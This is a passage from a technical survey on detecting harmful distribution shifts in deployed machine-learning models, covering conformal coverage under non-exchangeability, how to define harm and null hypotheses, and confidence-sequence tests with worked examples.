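Ordinary conformal prediction gives every calibration point a weight of 1, so its loss of coverage is at most roughly the average distance between the distribution of the data before and after a calibration point is swapped with the new point. If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution, so the bound is 0. If the observations are independent, the distance for the i-th calibration point is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between that point's distribution and the new point's.

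This is an upper limit, so a large value does not mean that the model has lost any coverage. In the running example, suppose the operator calibrates prediction sets to 90% coverage on a large source sample, using minus the probability of the true label as the score. By direct calculation, the sets then cover 95.7% of points in class 0 and 73.0% of points in class 1. If only the share of class 1 changes, d equals that change.

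| Share of class 1 in the target | Largest loss the bound allows | Actual change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 points | +3.4 points |
| 40% | 28 points | −3.4 points |
| 75% | 75 points | −11.3 points |

The first two rows have the same bound because total variation measures the size of a change but not its direction. Coverage improves in one and falls by less than the 5-point tolerance in the other. Barber and colleagues likewise note that the sets cover too little if outcomes become noisier over time and too much if they become less noisy. Fedorova and colleagues describe a case of decreasing noise, in which the images are ideal shapes with random noise added. New images then look less strange than old ones, so the p-values cluster near 1, and a bettor could win a large sum by betting against exchangeability even though the data are becoming easier to classify.

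In another example from Barber and colleagues, the label is 1 with probability 0.5 + ε at even time steps and 0.5 − ε at odd ones. The coverage loss is at most 4ε, or 4 percentage points for ε = 0.01, yet a long enough sequence is almost perfectly distinguishable from any exchangeable one. For ε = 0.01, a bettor who knows the pattern gains about 0.0002 per observation and raises an alarm after about 23,000.

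The choice of what to test also matters. Suppose the inputs are strongly autocorrelated, and the outcome is a linear function of them plus independent noise from a fixed distribution. The errors of a model with the right coefficients are just this noise, so they are exchangeable however the inputs move. Barber and colleagues show that this is still approximately true when the coefficients are estimated by least squares from enough data. The data can therefore be far from exchangeable while the errors are close to it, and an operator who tests only the errors would find little evidence against exchangeability.

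For many time series, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain that swapping two distant points separates each from its neighbours, which can change the joint distribution a great deal when short-term dependence is strong. Oliveira and colleagues avoid swaps and instead assume that every observation has the same distribution and that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. The second condition, called β-mixing, holds for many Markov chains and standard time-series models. They prove that, under these assumptions, ordinary split conformal prediction, which calibrates a fixed model on held-out data, loses at most a small amount of coverage.

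According to Barber and Pananjady, this penalty is of order √(t/n), where t is the mixing time (roughly the number of steps after which dependence has faded) and n is the number of calibration points. They improve the order to t/n and show that this is the best possible order for this class of streams. They prove this by swapping whole blocks of observations and deleting a short stretch, which keeps most neighbouring observations together.

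In the clustered-miss stream, the influence of one outcome on later ones shrinks by a factor of 0.44 per step and is below 2% after five steps. With t = 5, n = 1,000 and constant factors ignored, the older result bounds the loss of coverage at about 7 percentage points and the newer one at half a point. Autocorrelation that fades this fast would hardly affect coverage, even though a suitable bettor could detect it within a hundred observations.

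These results show that a guarantee can still be useful when exchangeability fails, but they don't show that departures are safe in general. The mixing results above apply to streams whose distribution stays the same, so they don't cover drift. Barber and colleagues also say that if the new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Studies that measured drift and performance together

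Whether real departures from exchangeability do harm is an empirical question. Barber and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on simulated and real data, with a target of 90%. In the simulations and the electricity study, they refitted a linear model to all the data so far at every time step.

| Data | Departure | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2,000 points | none | 90.0% |
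| Simulation, 2,000 points | coefficients jump twice | 83.5% |
| Simulation, 2,000 points | coefficients drift steadily | 83.8% |
| Electricity, 3,444 points, shuffled | none | 89.9% |
| Electricity, 3,444 points, original order | natural drift | 85.2% |
| US counties, 2020 election | training counties in the Eastern time zone, test counties elsewhere | 74.3% |

The electricity study is the most relevant to monitoring, because the drift is natural and the shuffled copy serves as a control. Coverage was 4.7 percentage points lower in the original order than in the shuffled copy. Average miscoverage was 14.8%, just within a tolerance of 5 points above the target. But coverage was too low for a long stretch in the middle, when the electricity transfers were noisier, and then recovered. An operator would call the drift benign based on the average for the whole period, but might call it harmful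 based on the middle stretch alone.

Barber and colleagues raised coverage on the electricity data without needing an alarm. They gave each past error 1% less weight for every step back in time, which brought coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than the original ones.

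The shift in the election example is clearly harmful. The forecaster was trained on 1,119 counties and tested on 1,957 others, and about a quarter of the test counties fell outside their prediction intervals instead of the expected tenth. The counties were split by geography to imitate the order in which they report, so this was not a test on a stream in its recorded order.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found both harmful and benign shifts when they corrupted images. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits with motion blur, a zigzag line across the image, or a random shift and distortion called "translate". They ran their monitor 50 times for each corruption to detect a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only "translate" was consistently harmful, although they consider it arguably the mildest of the three to the human eye.

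In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored prediction sets with a permitted miscoverage of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. When they lowered the permitted miscoverage to 5%, which makes the sets larger, the fog did less harm. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the predictions being monitored as well as on the change in the data.

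The image experiments support the claim that visible shifts are often harmless, with two reservations. The researchers made the shifts themselves, so the share of harmless ones does not show how common harmless shifts are in practice. And "benign" here mostly means that the monitor did not raise an alarm, which could also happen if the risk had risen slightly above the tolerance and the monitor needed more data to detect it.

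The studies also differ on whether an alarm for any departure from exchangeability would have been useful. It would have been useful for the shift to red wine, which worsened the predictions of Vovk and colleagues' models, and for the election split, which badly hurt coverage. It would have been mostly a nuisance for light fog, and its value for the electricity data is a matter of judgement.

### How far "almost never" holds

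The claim that real streams are almost never exchangeable rests more on reasoning than on counts of actual streams. The reasoning is strong for a model in use for years, because exchangeability is an exact condition and the seasons, the model's users and its own effects will change over that time.

We can't estimate from the measured cases how common departures are, because nobody chose the datasets at random. Fedorova and colleagues describe the digits as well known not to be perfectly exchangeable, and they placed the 7,291 training examples before the 2,007 test examples. The datasets are also benchmark files, not logs from deployed models. They show that real data can depart very far from exchangeability, but not that nearly all streams do.

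The claim that real streams are "almost never" exchangeable is also less convincing for short streams and for streams of errors. The first 650 absences at the courier company gave no clear evidence of a departure, and a model's errors can be close to exchangeable when its inputs are not. Some data are exchangeable by design, such as records that an auditor draws at random from a fixed archive.

The case against exchangeability alarms requires only that harmless departures cause a large share of the alarms operators would receive. To measure that share, someone would have to run an exchangeability test and a risk monitor side by side on many deployed models and count how often the test raises an alarm while the risk stays within tolerance.

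## What should count as harm, and how is it written as a hypothesis?

To define harm, the user has to choose a loss and a limit on the risk, and decide whether the limit applies to an average over time or to every moment. The same change in the data can be benign under one set of choices and harmful under another, so any count of harmful shifts would depend on these choices.

### Choosing the loss

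Podkopaev and Ramdas describe several losses for monitoring a classifier, including these four.

| Loss | Value for one prediction |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | 1 if the predicted label is wrong, 0 if it is right |
| Cost-weighted error | the cost of an error on the true class, divided by the largest such cost, if the label is wrong; 0 if it is right |
| Brier score | ½ Σₖ (pₖ − hₖ)², where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and hₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others |
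| Miscoverage | 1 if the prediction set misses the true label, 0 if it contains it |

Misclassification risk counts all errors equally, although missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than wrongly suspecting one. Cost weights can change whether a shift counts as harmful. In the running example, suppose an error on class 0 has five times the weight of an error on class 1. If π is the share of class 1, the cost-weighted risk is 0.061 · (1 − π) + 0.065 · π, which is almost the same for every π, so no pure label shift could be harmful at a tolerance of 0.05. If errors on class 1 have the larger weight instead, a rise in the share from 25% to 75% nearly triples the cost-weighted risk, from 0.091 to 0.248, while the plain error rate only doubles.

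The Brier score also penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose a model with two classes is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its Brier risk is 0.8 · 0.04 + 0.2 · 0.64 = 0.16. If the inputs change so that it reports 99% but is still right only 80% of the time, its error rate stays the same and its Brier risk rises to 0.196. The increase matters to a doctor who relies on the stated probability, but not to one who only reads the label.

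With more than two classes, the score has several versions, including a top-label version that uses only the probability of the predicted class. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the versions on a simulated problem with four overlapping classes. Label shift raised all of them by similar amounts on average, but the top-label version did not rise significantly where the classes overlapped most.

All four losses in the table are bounded, and Timans and colleagues call boundedness the key restriction of their method. Some common losses aren't bounded. The logarithmic loss is infinite if the model gives the true label a probability of 0. In regression, the squared error is bounded only if the outcomes are. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider bounded outcomes a reasonable assumption for rain or snow, but possibly not for financial losses.

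A sample can easily miss a rare loss that accounts for all of the risk. Suppose the loss is 10,000 once in every 10,000 predictions and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1, but a sample of 1,000 predictions has about a 90% chance of containing no loss. To bound the loss, an operator could cap it at 100, but the risk of the capped loss is only 0.01, so her monitor would leave out 99% of the harm.

### Choosing the limit

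The limit is the highest risk the user accepts without an alarm. If R_S is the source risk, she can set the limit in three ways:

- **Absolute increase:** limit = R_S + ε. For example, the error rate may rise by 5 percentage points.
- **Relative increase:** limit = (1 + ε) · R_S. For example, the error rate may rise by half.
- **Fixed level:** limit = c. For example, accuracy must not fall below 80%, so c = 0.20.

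The tolerance is ε in the first case, ε · R_S in the second and c − R_S in the third. How much the choice matters depends on how good the model was originally.

| Source risk | Limit with an absolute increase of 0.05 | Limit with a relative increase of 50% | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.200 |
| 0.127 (running example) | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.200 (already exceeded) |

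In the running example, the limits are close together, and the shift becomes harmful when the share of class 1 reaches 44%, 49% or 52%, depending on the limit. For a very accurate model, they are far apart. If the limit is an absolute increase of 0.05, a model with a 1% error rate could make six times as many errors before the shift counted as harmful.

A relative limit avoids this but requires a precise estimate of the source risk. In a source sample of 1,000 labeled examples, a model with a 1% error rate makes about 10 errors, and the estimated rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The limit is 0.5 points above the true rate, so sampling error could account for much of the apparent margin.

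A fixed limit needs no source sample, and Timans and colleagues use one throughout. It suits a user whose requirement is set externally, such as by a contract or a safety rule. But exceeding it does not by itself show that anything has changed, because the model may have been over the limit from the start.

### Three null hypotheses

The user also has to say when the limit applies. Podkopaev and Ramdas define the constant-risk and running-risk hypotheses in the table below, and Timans and colleagues define the conditional-risk hypothesis. Each null hypothesis is that there is no harm, so rejecting it raises an alarm.

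| Null hypothesis | Condition |
|---|---|
| Constant risk | R_T ≤ limit, where R_T is the single risk on the target |
| Running risk | (R₁ + … + Rₜ)/t ≤ limit at every time t, where Rᵢ is the risk at step i |
| Conditional risk | E(loss at step t, given everything observed before t) ≤ limit at every time t |

Under the constant-risk hypothesis, the target data are independent draws from one distribution, which may differ from the source. This would suit a hospital that installs a model developed elsewhere and expects its mix of patients to stay stable. The purpose of the test is to detect whether the model performs worse at the hospital than it did at the original site.

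The running-risk hypothesis allows the target to keep changing but limits the user's total expected losses. If the limit is 0.177, the expected number of errors in the first 1,000 predictions is at most 177 under this hypothesis, however the errors are spread over time. A lender who cares about the total number of bad loans might choose it.

Under the conditional-risk hypothesis, the limit applies to each prediction separately, so the model's good record in the spring can't offset a high risk for a patient who arrives during a bad week. The risk is conditioned on everything observed before t, which does not include the new input. In the running example, the classifier is wrong half the time about a point exactly on its threshold, even at the source, so a hypothesis that also conditioned on the new input would be false before any shift.

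If the conditional risk never exceeds the limit, the running risk can't exceed it either, because it is an average of risks that are all within the limit. The reverse isn't true. In the stream with clustered misses, the running risk stays within a limit of 15%, but the conditional-risk hypothesis fails after the first miss, when the conditional risk jumps to 50%. (Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent observations, so this stream lies outside their setting.)

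In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang and colleagues monitor the running risk to detect persistent degradation. They say that methods like that of Timans and colleagues are designed to detect instantaneous violations instead.

This description is useful but inexact, because the effect of a bad spell on the running risk depends on when it happens. Suppose the share of class 1 is 75% during a bad spell of 100 observations and 25% otherwise. If the spell comes first, the running risk is 0.260 by its end, and the running-risk hypothesis is false. If the same spell comes after 1,000 normal observations, the running risk never exceeds 0.139, and the hypothesis is true.

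A monitor also cannot be expected to catch every momentary violation. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model treats two groups equally over time. Its null hypothesis is that the groups' average predictions are equal at every step, but it guarantees detection only if a gap opens and stays open. A test that had to catch every short-lived gap would need its wealth to grow too fast. A gap that closes again may still cause an alarm if it lasts long enough.

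### The 10%-to-45% drift under each hypothesis

The slow drift that Podkopaev and Ramdas call benign shows how the hypotheses can lead to different conclusions. The table below gives four of its eight steps. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 0.177. The observations are independent, so the conditional risk is the current error rate.

| Observations | Share of class 1 | Current error rate | Running risk at the end of the step |
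|---|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | 10% | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 226–300 | 25% | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| 451–525 | 40% | 0.167 | 0.127 |
| 526–600 | 45% | 0.180 | 0.134 |

The running risk stays well below the limit, so under the running-risk hypothesis the drift is benign, as Podkopaev and Ramdas say. Under the conditional-risk hypothesis, the drift becomes harmful at observation 526, when the error rate reaches 0.180, 0.053 above the source rate. The constant-risk hypothesis doesn't apply, because there is no single target risk. An operator who assumed there was one and pooled all 600 observations would estimate a risk of about 0.134 and see no harm.

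The disagreement hardly matters in this case because the last step exceeds the limit by only 0.003. By the rule of thumb for the time to alarm, a bettor with α = 0.05 would need around 90,000 labels to detect an excess that small.

The difference between the current error rate and the running risk would matter if the drift continued. By observation 600, the model has 80 expected errors, 26 fewer than the limit allows. If the share of class 1 now jumps to 75%, the current error rate of 0.260 is far above the limit, but the running risk doesn't cross it for another 314 observations, because the extra errors must first use up that margin of 26. A user who cares about total errors may find this delay acceptable, though the people who receive those 314 predictions may not.

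### Who decides how much harm is tolerable?

The tolerance in all three hypotheses can be criticised as arbitrary, because it depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't settle. But an exchangeability test doesn't avoid that judgement, since it effectively sets the tolerance for any change at zero.

The user can often derive a tolerance from her costs. Suppose retraining costs as much as 250 errors and the model will make 10,000 predictions before its next scheduled update. If retraining would remove the whole increase in the error rate, it pays for itself once that increase reaches 250/10,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

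A larger tolerance also makes the monitor slower to detect shifts well beyond it. When Chugg and colleagues allow a difference of up to ε between two groups, their bound on the expected time to detect a true difference Δ grows roughly as 1/(Δ − ε)². If the same relation holds for a rise in risk of 0.133, as in the running example at a share of 75%, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 makes the wait about six times as long.

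A more serious objection is that the risk can rise because the task has become harder, even if no other model would do much better. In the running example, raising the share of class 1 from 25% to 50% raises the error rate from 0.127 to 0.193, which counts as harmful at a tolerance of 0.05. But the best possible classifier for an even mix has an error rate of 0.159, so retraining could remove only about half of the increase in error.

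The Brier score has the same property. A forecaster who always reports the true share π of class 1 has a Brier risk of π(1 − π), which rises from 0.19 to 0.25 as the class mix becomes even, although the forecasts remain as well calibrated as before. A monitor could compare the model's risk with the lowest achievable risk, but nobody knows the lowest achievable risk on real data. The user can still allow for this when she sets the tolerance. If she expects retraining to remove half of any increase, the break-even point in the cost example doubles to 5 points.

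The absence of an alarm also isn't evidence of safety, because the model is presumed safe until the data show otherwise. Timans and colleagues point out that the two hypotheses can be swapped when the data are independent draws from one distribution. The null hypothesis is then that the risk is above the limit, the bettor makes money when losses are below the limit, and large wealth is evidence that the model is safe. This would suit a trial before full deployment, but if the stream may change, evidence that the model was safe last month doesn't show that it will be safe next month.

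### Harm to a small group

An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for all users, then rises to 60% for 5% of them. The overall risk rises by only 0.05 · 0.50 = 0.025, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. If the model were wrong about every user in this group, the overall risk would still rise by only 0.045, so no increase in this group's error rate alone could count as harmful under this tolerance. If the group's error rate rose to 60% while the rate for the other 95% fell to 7%, the overall risk would fall.

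The usual reply is to monitor each group separately. To keep the total false-alarm probability at α, a Bonferroni correction allots α/K to each of K monitors, so each must reach a wealth of K/α instead of 1/α. Timans and colleagues run one monitor for each of many candidate decision thresholds without such a correction, and they warn that their guarantee holds over time for each threshold but not for all thresholds together.

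Chugg and colleagues divide the budget in this way to audit fairness. With J + 1 groups, they compare each group with the next one on the list, which takes J tests, and reject when the wealth in any test reaches J/α. But they test whether the groups differ, not whether each group's risk is within a limit. If the model became equally worse for every group, the differences between groups would not change, so their tests would not detect the decline. To detect harm, an operator can divide the budget the same way but test each group's risk against its own limit.

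Splitting the budget delays the alarm only slightly, because the time to alarm depends on the logarithm of the threshold. With 10 groups and α = 0.05, log wealth has to reach 5.3 instead of 3.0. Small groups cause a longer delay because they supply few labels. Suppose each group's limit is 15% and the affected group makes up 5% of users. The table shows the approximate wait for a bettor who uses the best bet from the start.

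| Error rate in the group after the shift | Labels needed from the group | Labels from all users in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 10 | about 200 |
| 20% | about 590 | nearly 12,000 |

So separate monitors work well against a severe decline in a small group, but they are slow to detect a moderate one. They also protect only the groups that the operator defined. If the affected users share something she didn't record, such as an old type of scanner, their errors are again averaged with everyone else's.

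### Harm defined by outliers

Harm can also be defined without a loss. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, also argues that tests for any difference raise too many false alarms, and proposes a method called D-SOS that compares outlier scores. An outlier score measures how unusual an observation is, by a standard that the user chooses. For a given threshold, the contamination rate is the share of observations whose score is above it. D-SOS compares the contamination rates of the training sample and the new sample at many thresholds, giving some thresholds more weight than others. The null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the training sample, so having fewer outliers is not evidence of harm. This resembles a noninferiority trial in medicine, which tests whether a new drug is not much worse than the old one.

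The main advantage is that the score can be computed from the inputs alone. The operator can therefore test for an adverse shift before true labels arrive, whereas a risk monitor of the kind described above needs those labels.

A score based on inputs is an imperfect measure of harm, because inputs can be unusual without the predictions being bad. In the running example, suppose the inputs move to around −5 on the first axis, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Every new point is then an extreme outlier, but almost all of them belong to class 0, and the classifier is nearly always right. The score can also miss harm. If the labels of ordinary-looking points change, as with the new microbial strain in the sepsis example, the score stays the same while the error rate rises.

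Kamulete allows for this by letting users choose scores that stand in for predictive performance. If the score is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the contamination rate at any threshold between 0 and 1 is the error rate, and the two definitions nearly coincide. But that score needs true labels, so the method loses its main advantage.

Podkopaev and Ramdas agree with Kamulete that an alarm should not respond to every shift, but they prefer to measure harm by a loss the user chooses. Their more important objection is that D-SOS is meant to be run once, such as at the end of a year. If an operator repeated it every week without a correction, the chance of a false alarm would grow, as it would with any fixed-sample test.

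## How does a test built from confidence sequences work?

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm by estimating the source risk and the target risk, each with a margin for error. They raise an alarm when the lowest plausible target risk exceeds the highest plausible source risk by more than the tolerance. Unlike with D-SOS, the operator can check the result after every label.

It can do so because it uses a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has an interval for every sample size, and with probability 95% all of them contain their targets at once. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. To detect harm, the operator needs only the lower ends of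 the intervals.

### The algorithm

Before deployment, the operator chooses a loss, a tolerance ε and two error levels, α_S for the source and α_T for the target. The test then has three steps:

1. Take the average loss on a labelled source sample that the model never trained on, and add a margin. The result, U, is an upper confidence bound: the true source risk exceeds it with probability at most α_S.
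2. Each time a true label arrives in deployment, update the average loss on the target and subtract a margin. The result after t labels is L_t. The probability that L_t is ever above the true target risk, at any t, is at most α_T.
3. Raise the alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

The source sample has a fixed size and the operator uses it once, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough for U. She checks L_t repeatedly, so it must come from a confidence sequence.

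For a relative limit, the condition in the last step becomes L_t > (1 + ε) · U. For a fixed limit c, it becomes L_t > c, and the operator can use the whole error budget for the target.

### Why false alarms stay rare

Suppose there is no harm, so the running risk never exceeds R_S + ε, where R_S is the true source risk. Consider two events:

- U is at least as large as R_S.
- L_t is no larger than the running risk at any time t.

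If both events occur, then at every time t

L_t ≤ running risk at t ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε,

so the alarm never sounds. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the events to fail. The first fails with probability at most α_S and the second with probability at most α_T. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum (this is the union bound), so

P(a false alarm ever occurs) ≤ α_S + α_T.

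The same argument works for the constant-risk hypothesis, and for a relative limit after multiplying R_S and U by 1 + ε. It requires no assumption about how the errors in the two bounds are related. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically split the error budget equally, so each bound gets 2.5% when the total is 5%.

In practice, false alarms should be much rarer than this limit. Even when the target risk is exactly at the edge of harm, a false alarm requires L_t to exceed the target risk by more than U exceeds the source risk, a gap that is typically about 0.025 with 1,000 source labels.

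However, an error in U is permanent. If an operator runs 50 monitors against the same source sample and that sample happens to contain too few errors, the threshold is too low for all 50.

### From one look to a confidence sequence

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the upper bound at error level α is

U = average loss + √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

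With n = 1,000 and α = 0.025, the margin is 0.043. This margin is valid for a single look, which is enough because the source sample is evaluated only once.

To get a bound for all times, we can return to test supermartingales. Let Z₁, Z₂, … be the target losses, and suppose for now that they all have mean μ. Hoeffding also showed that the expected value of exp(λ(Zᵢ − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/8) for any fixed λ. The process

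Mₜ = exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − μ) − tλ²/8)

is therefore a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, it stays below 1/α_T forever with probability at least 1 − α_T. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for all t at once,

μ > average loss − ln(1/α_T)/(λt) − λ/8.

The term ln(1/α_T)/(λt) shrinks as labels arrive, but λ/8 does not. If the operator picks λ = 0.172, the margin after 1,000 labels is 0.043, the same as for a single look, but it can never fall below 0.021. A smaller λ makes the margin tighter late in the stream but looser early on, so no single value is good throughout.

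One remedy is to change λ over time. This is called predictable mixing, because the operator must choose each λᵢ before she sees Zᵢ. The lower bound becomes

L_t = (Σ λᵢZᵢ − ln(1/α_T) − Σ cᵢ) / Σ λᵢ, with cᵢ = λᵢ²/8.

Podkopaev and Ramdas let λᵢ fall roughly as 1/√(i ln i), and the margin then shrinks to zero.

### Why adapting to the variance helps

Hoeffding's bound uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1. Their variance can be at most 1/4, and the bound is wide enough to cover that worst case. At an error rate of 12.7%, the variance is 0.127 · 0.873 ≈ 0.111, so the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 in the worst case. At an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation is 0.1.

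An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variation observed in the data instead. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives a predictably mixed version, which has the same form as the bound above but with

cᵢ = (Zᵢ − Ẑᵢ)² · ψ(λᵢ), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here Ẑᵢ is a prediction of the next loss from earlier ones, such as their average. For small λ, ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2. Hoeffding's λ²/8 is the same expression with the squared deviation fixed at 1/4. The empirical version uses a measured variance instead of the worst-case one, so the operator doesn't need to know the variance in advance.

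Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the bounds using source samples from the running example. With 1,000 labels, the margin was around 0.025 for the variance-adaptive bounds and 0.043 for Hoeffding's.

Howard and colleagues compared their empirical Bernstein bound with Hoeffding's in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations for each of three distributions. For a fair coin, which has the largest possible variance, their bound was only slightly wider than Hoeffding's. For an event with a 1% chance, Hoeffding's bound was far too wide. This second case is relevant to accurate models, because their errors are also rare. They also tried inserting the estimated variance into a formula meant for a known variance. The resulting intervals were narrower than the empirical Bernstein ones, but they missed the true mean too often.

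### A bound for a changing risk

So far, all the losses have had the same mean. If the target drifts, the predictably mixed bounds estimate the wrong quantity. They weight the loss at step i by λᵢ, which declines over time, so they put a lower bound on an average of the risks that gives early predictions more weight.

For example, suppose the error rate is 0.127 for the first 1,000 labels and 0.260 for the next 1,000. The running risk is then 0.194, but the average weighted by a typical sequence of λᵢ is only about 0.16. A lower bound on 0.16 says little about a running risk of 0.194, and a test based on it will be slow to notice the decline. (It would still control false alarms. Because the weights never increase, the weighted average is itself an average of past running risks, so it can't exceed the limit unless one of them has.)

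The conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound of Howard and colleagues avoids unequal weights by keeping λ fixed for the whole stream. Let R̄_t be the running risk, and define

- S_t = t · (average loss − R̄_t), the total error in the estimate so far;
- V_t = Σ (Zᵢ − Ẑᵢ)², the total squared prediction error so far.

For each λ between 0 and 1, exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) is bounded by a test supermartingale, even if every loss has a different mean. To avoid choosing one λ, Howard and colleagues average over many, much as the simple mixture divides a bettor's capital among many bets. If F is a probability distribution on λ, then

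m(S_t, V_t) = ∫ exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) dF(λ)

stays below 1/α_T forever with probability at least 1 − α_T. Let u(v) be the largest s for which m(s, v) is still below 1/α_T. The lower bound is then

L_t = average loss − u(V_t)/t.

All losses have equal weight, so the bound applies to the running risk itself. "Conjugate" means choosing F so that the integral has a closed-form formula. A gamma distribution works here, but a computer still has to solve for u.

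Howard and colleagues also give a version that needs no solver. At α_T = 0.025, its margin is

[1.7 √(V_t (ln ln(2V_t) + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln(2V_t) + 13] / t,

with V_t replaced by 1 if it is smaller than 1. It is wider than the mixture at the sample sizes in the example below, and Howard and colleagues recommend mixtures for practical use.

The predictions Ẑᵢ can be anything computed from past data. If a hospital's model makes more errors at weekends, the operator can predict a higher loss on Saturdays, which reduces V_t and tightens the bound. A bad prediction widens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

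The operator also has to tune the mixture to be tightest at a sample size she chooses, though the exact choice matters little. For a similar mixture based on normal distributions, with two-sided 95% coverage, the margin is about 3.0 standard errors at the chosen size and 3.6 at a hundred times that size, compared with 1.96 for a single look. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows with the square of the margin in standard errors, so being able to check at any time requires, at best, a little more than twice as many labels as a single look.

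### Is it still the only bound for drift?

Of the candidate bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas considered, only the conjugate mixture tracked a changing risk. Their betting bounds assumed a common mean. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives another bound that allows the mean to change. It is centred on the plain average of the losses, and its formula needs no numerical solution.

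They found it to be the tightest closed-form bound for a changing mean at sample sizes up to about a million. It was tighter than Howard and colleagues' closed form except on extremely large samples. From about 500 to 1,000 observations onwards, it was also tighter than the predictably mixed bound, which requires a constant mean.

The new bound is less attractive for a monitor that counts errors. For independent draws from one distribution, its width in the long run is proportional to √(2E[ψ(|Z − μ|)]), while the width of a comparable bound that uses the true variance is proportional to the standard deviation. The two are close when losses stay near their mean, which right-or-wrong losses never do. At an error rate of 0.26, the values are 0.61 and 0.44, so the new bound is eventually about 40% wider than the one that uses the true variance. An operator monitoring errors may therefore do better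 with the numerical mixture, which Chugg and Ramdas did not include in their comparison with closed-form bounds.

### What does the bound estimate when data are dependent?

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that target observations are independent, though each may have its own distribution, and that the source sample consists of independent draws from one distribution. If an operator takes all her source labels from one unusual week, U may be too low for the source as a whole, and no bound on the target can correct this.

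The theorem of Howard and colleagues does not require independent observations. For dependent data, the bound applies to the average of the conditional risks so far. If the observations are independent, this average equals the running risk.

The running risk and the average conditional risk can differ in the stream with clustered misses, where the conditional risk is 50% after a miss and 5.6% after a hit. The running risk is always 10%, but the average conditional risk is about 14% if 20 of the first 100 sets miss and about 8% if 5 miss. The test is therefore estimating a random quantity. An alarm means that the average conditional risk has exceeded the limit, which can happen for a while even if the running risk has not. Over a long stretch of this stream, the average conditional risk also settles near 10%.

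The false-alarm guarantee also holds under the conditional-risk hypothesis, because if every risk is within the limit, so is their average. The test may be slow to detect brief violations, though.

### Working through the running example

Suppose the classifier makes 127 errors on 1,000 labeled source examples, so its estimated source error is 0.127. The tolerance is 0.05, and each bound has an error level of 0.025. After deployment, the share of class 1 rises to 75% and the error rate to 0.260.

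The true rise is 0.133. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.050 and the source margin of 0.025 leaves 0.058. With Hoeffding's bound, the source margin is 0.043 and the remainder is 0.040. The threshold U + ε is 0.202 in the first case and 0.220 in the second, and the alarm sounds once the margin on the target is smaller than the remainder.

The table gives the approximate number of target labels at which this happens if the observed error rate stays close to 0.260. The conjugate mixture in the table is tuned to be tightest after about 500 labels.

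| Bound on the target | Source margin | Room left for the target margin | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, predictably mixed | 0.043 | 0.040 | about 3,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, predictably mixed | 0.025 | 0.058 | about 780 |
| Empirical Bernstein, conjugate mixture | 0.025 | 0.058 | about 640 |
| Empirical Bernstein, closed form of Howard and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.058 | about 1,500 |

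Individual runs can differ from these figures by several hundred labels because the observed error rate fluctuates. Adapting to the variance still cuts the wait from thousands of labels to hundreds, partly by lowering the threshold and partly by tightening the bound on the target.

Uncertainty about the source error also delays detection. The conjugate mixture would need about 330 labels if the source error were known exactly, and it needs roughly twice as many when that error is estimated from a sample of 1,000.

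It also leaves a range of harmful shifts that the test will usually miss, however many target labels arrive. A shift is harmful when the error rate exceeds 0.177, which happens once class 1's share passes 44%. But L_t can't stay above 0.202 unless the true error rate is at least that high, which requires a share of about 53%. With Hoeffding's margin, the share would have to reach 60%. More source labels would narrow this gap. With 10,000 of them, the margin would fall to about 0.008 and the share needed to about 47%. So an operator who wants to detect shifts just beyond the tolerance should spend her labelling budget on the source sample before deployment.

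Labels often arrive in batches. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the operator to recompute the bound after each batch while still counting every loss separately. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* instead restates the test so that each batch's average loss is a single observation. The guarantee still holds, but the conjugate-mixture margin can't be smaller than ln(1/α_T)/t, where t now counts batches. In the example, the alarm would need at least 64 batches. If each batch has 50 labels, that is 3,200 labels instead of about 640.

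### Simulated label shift

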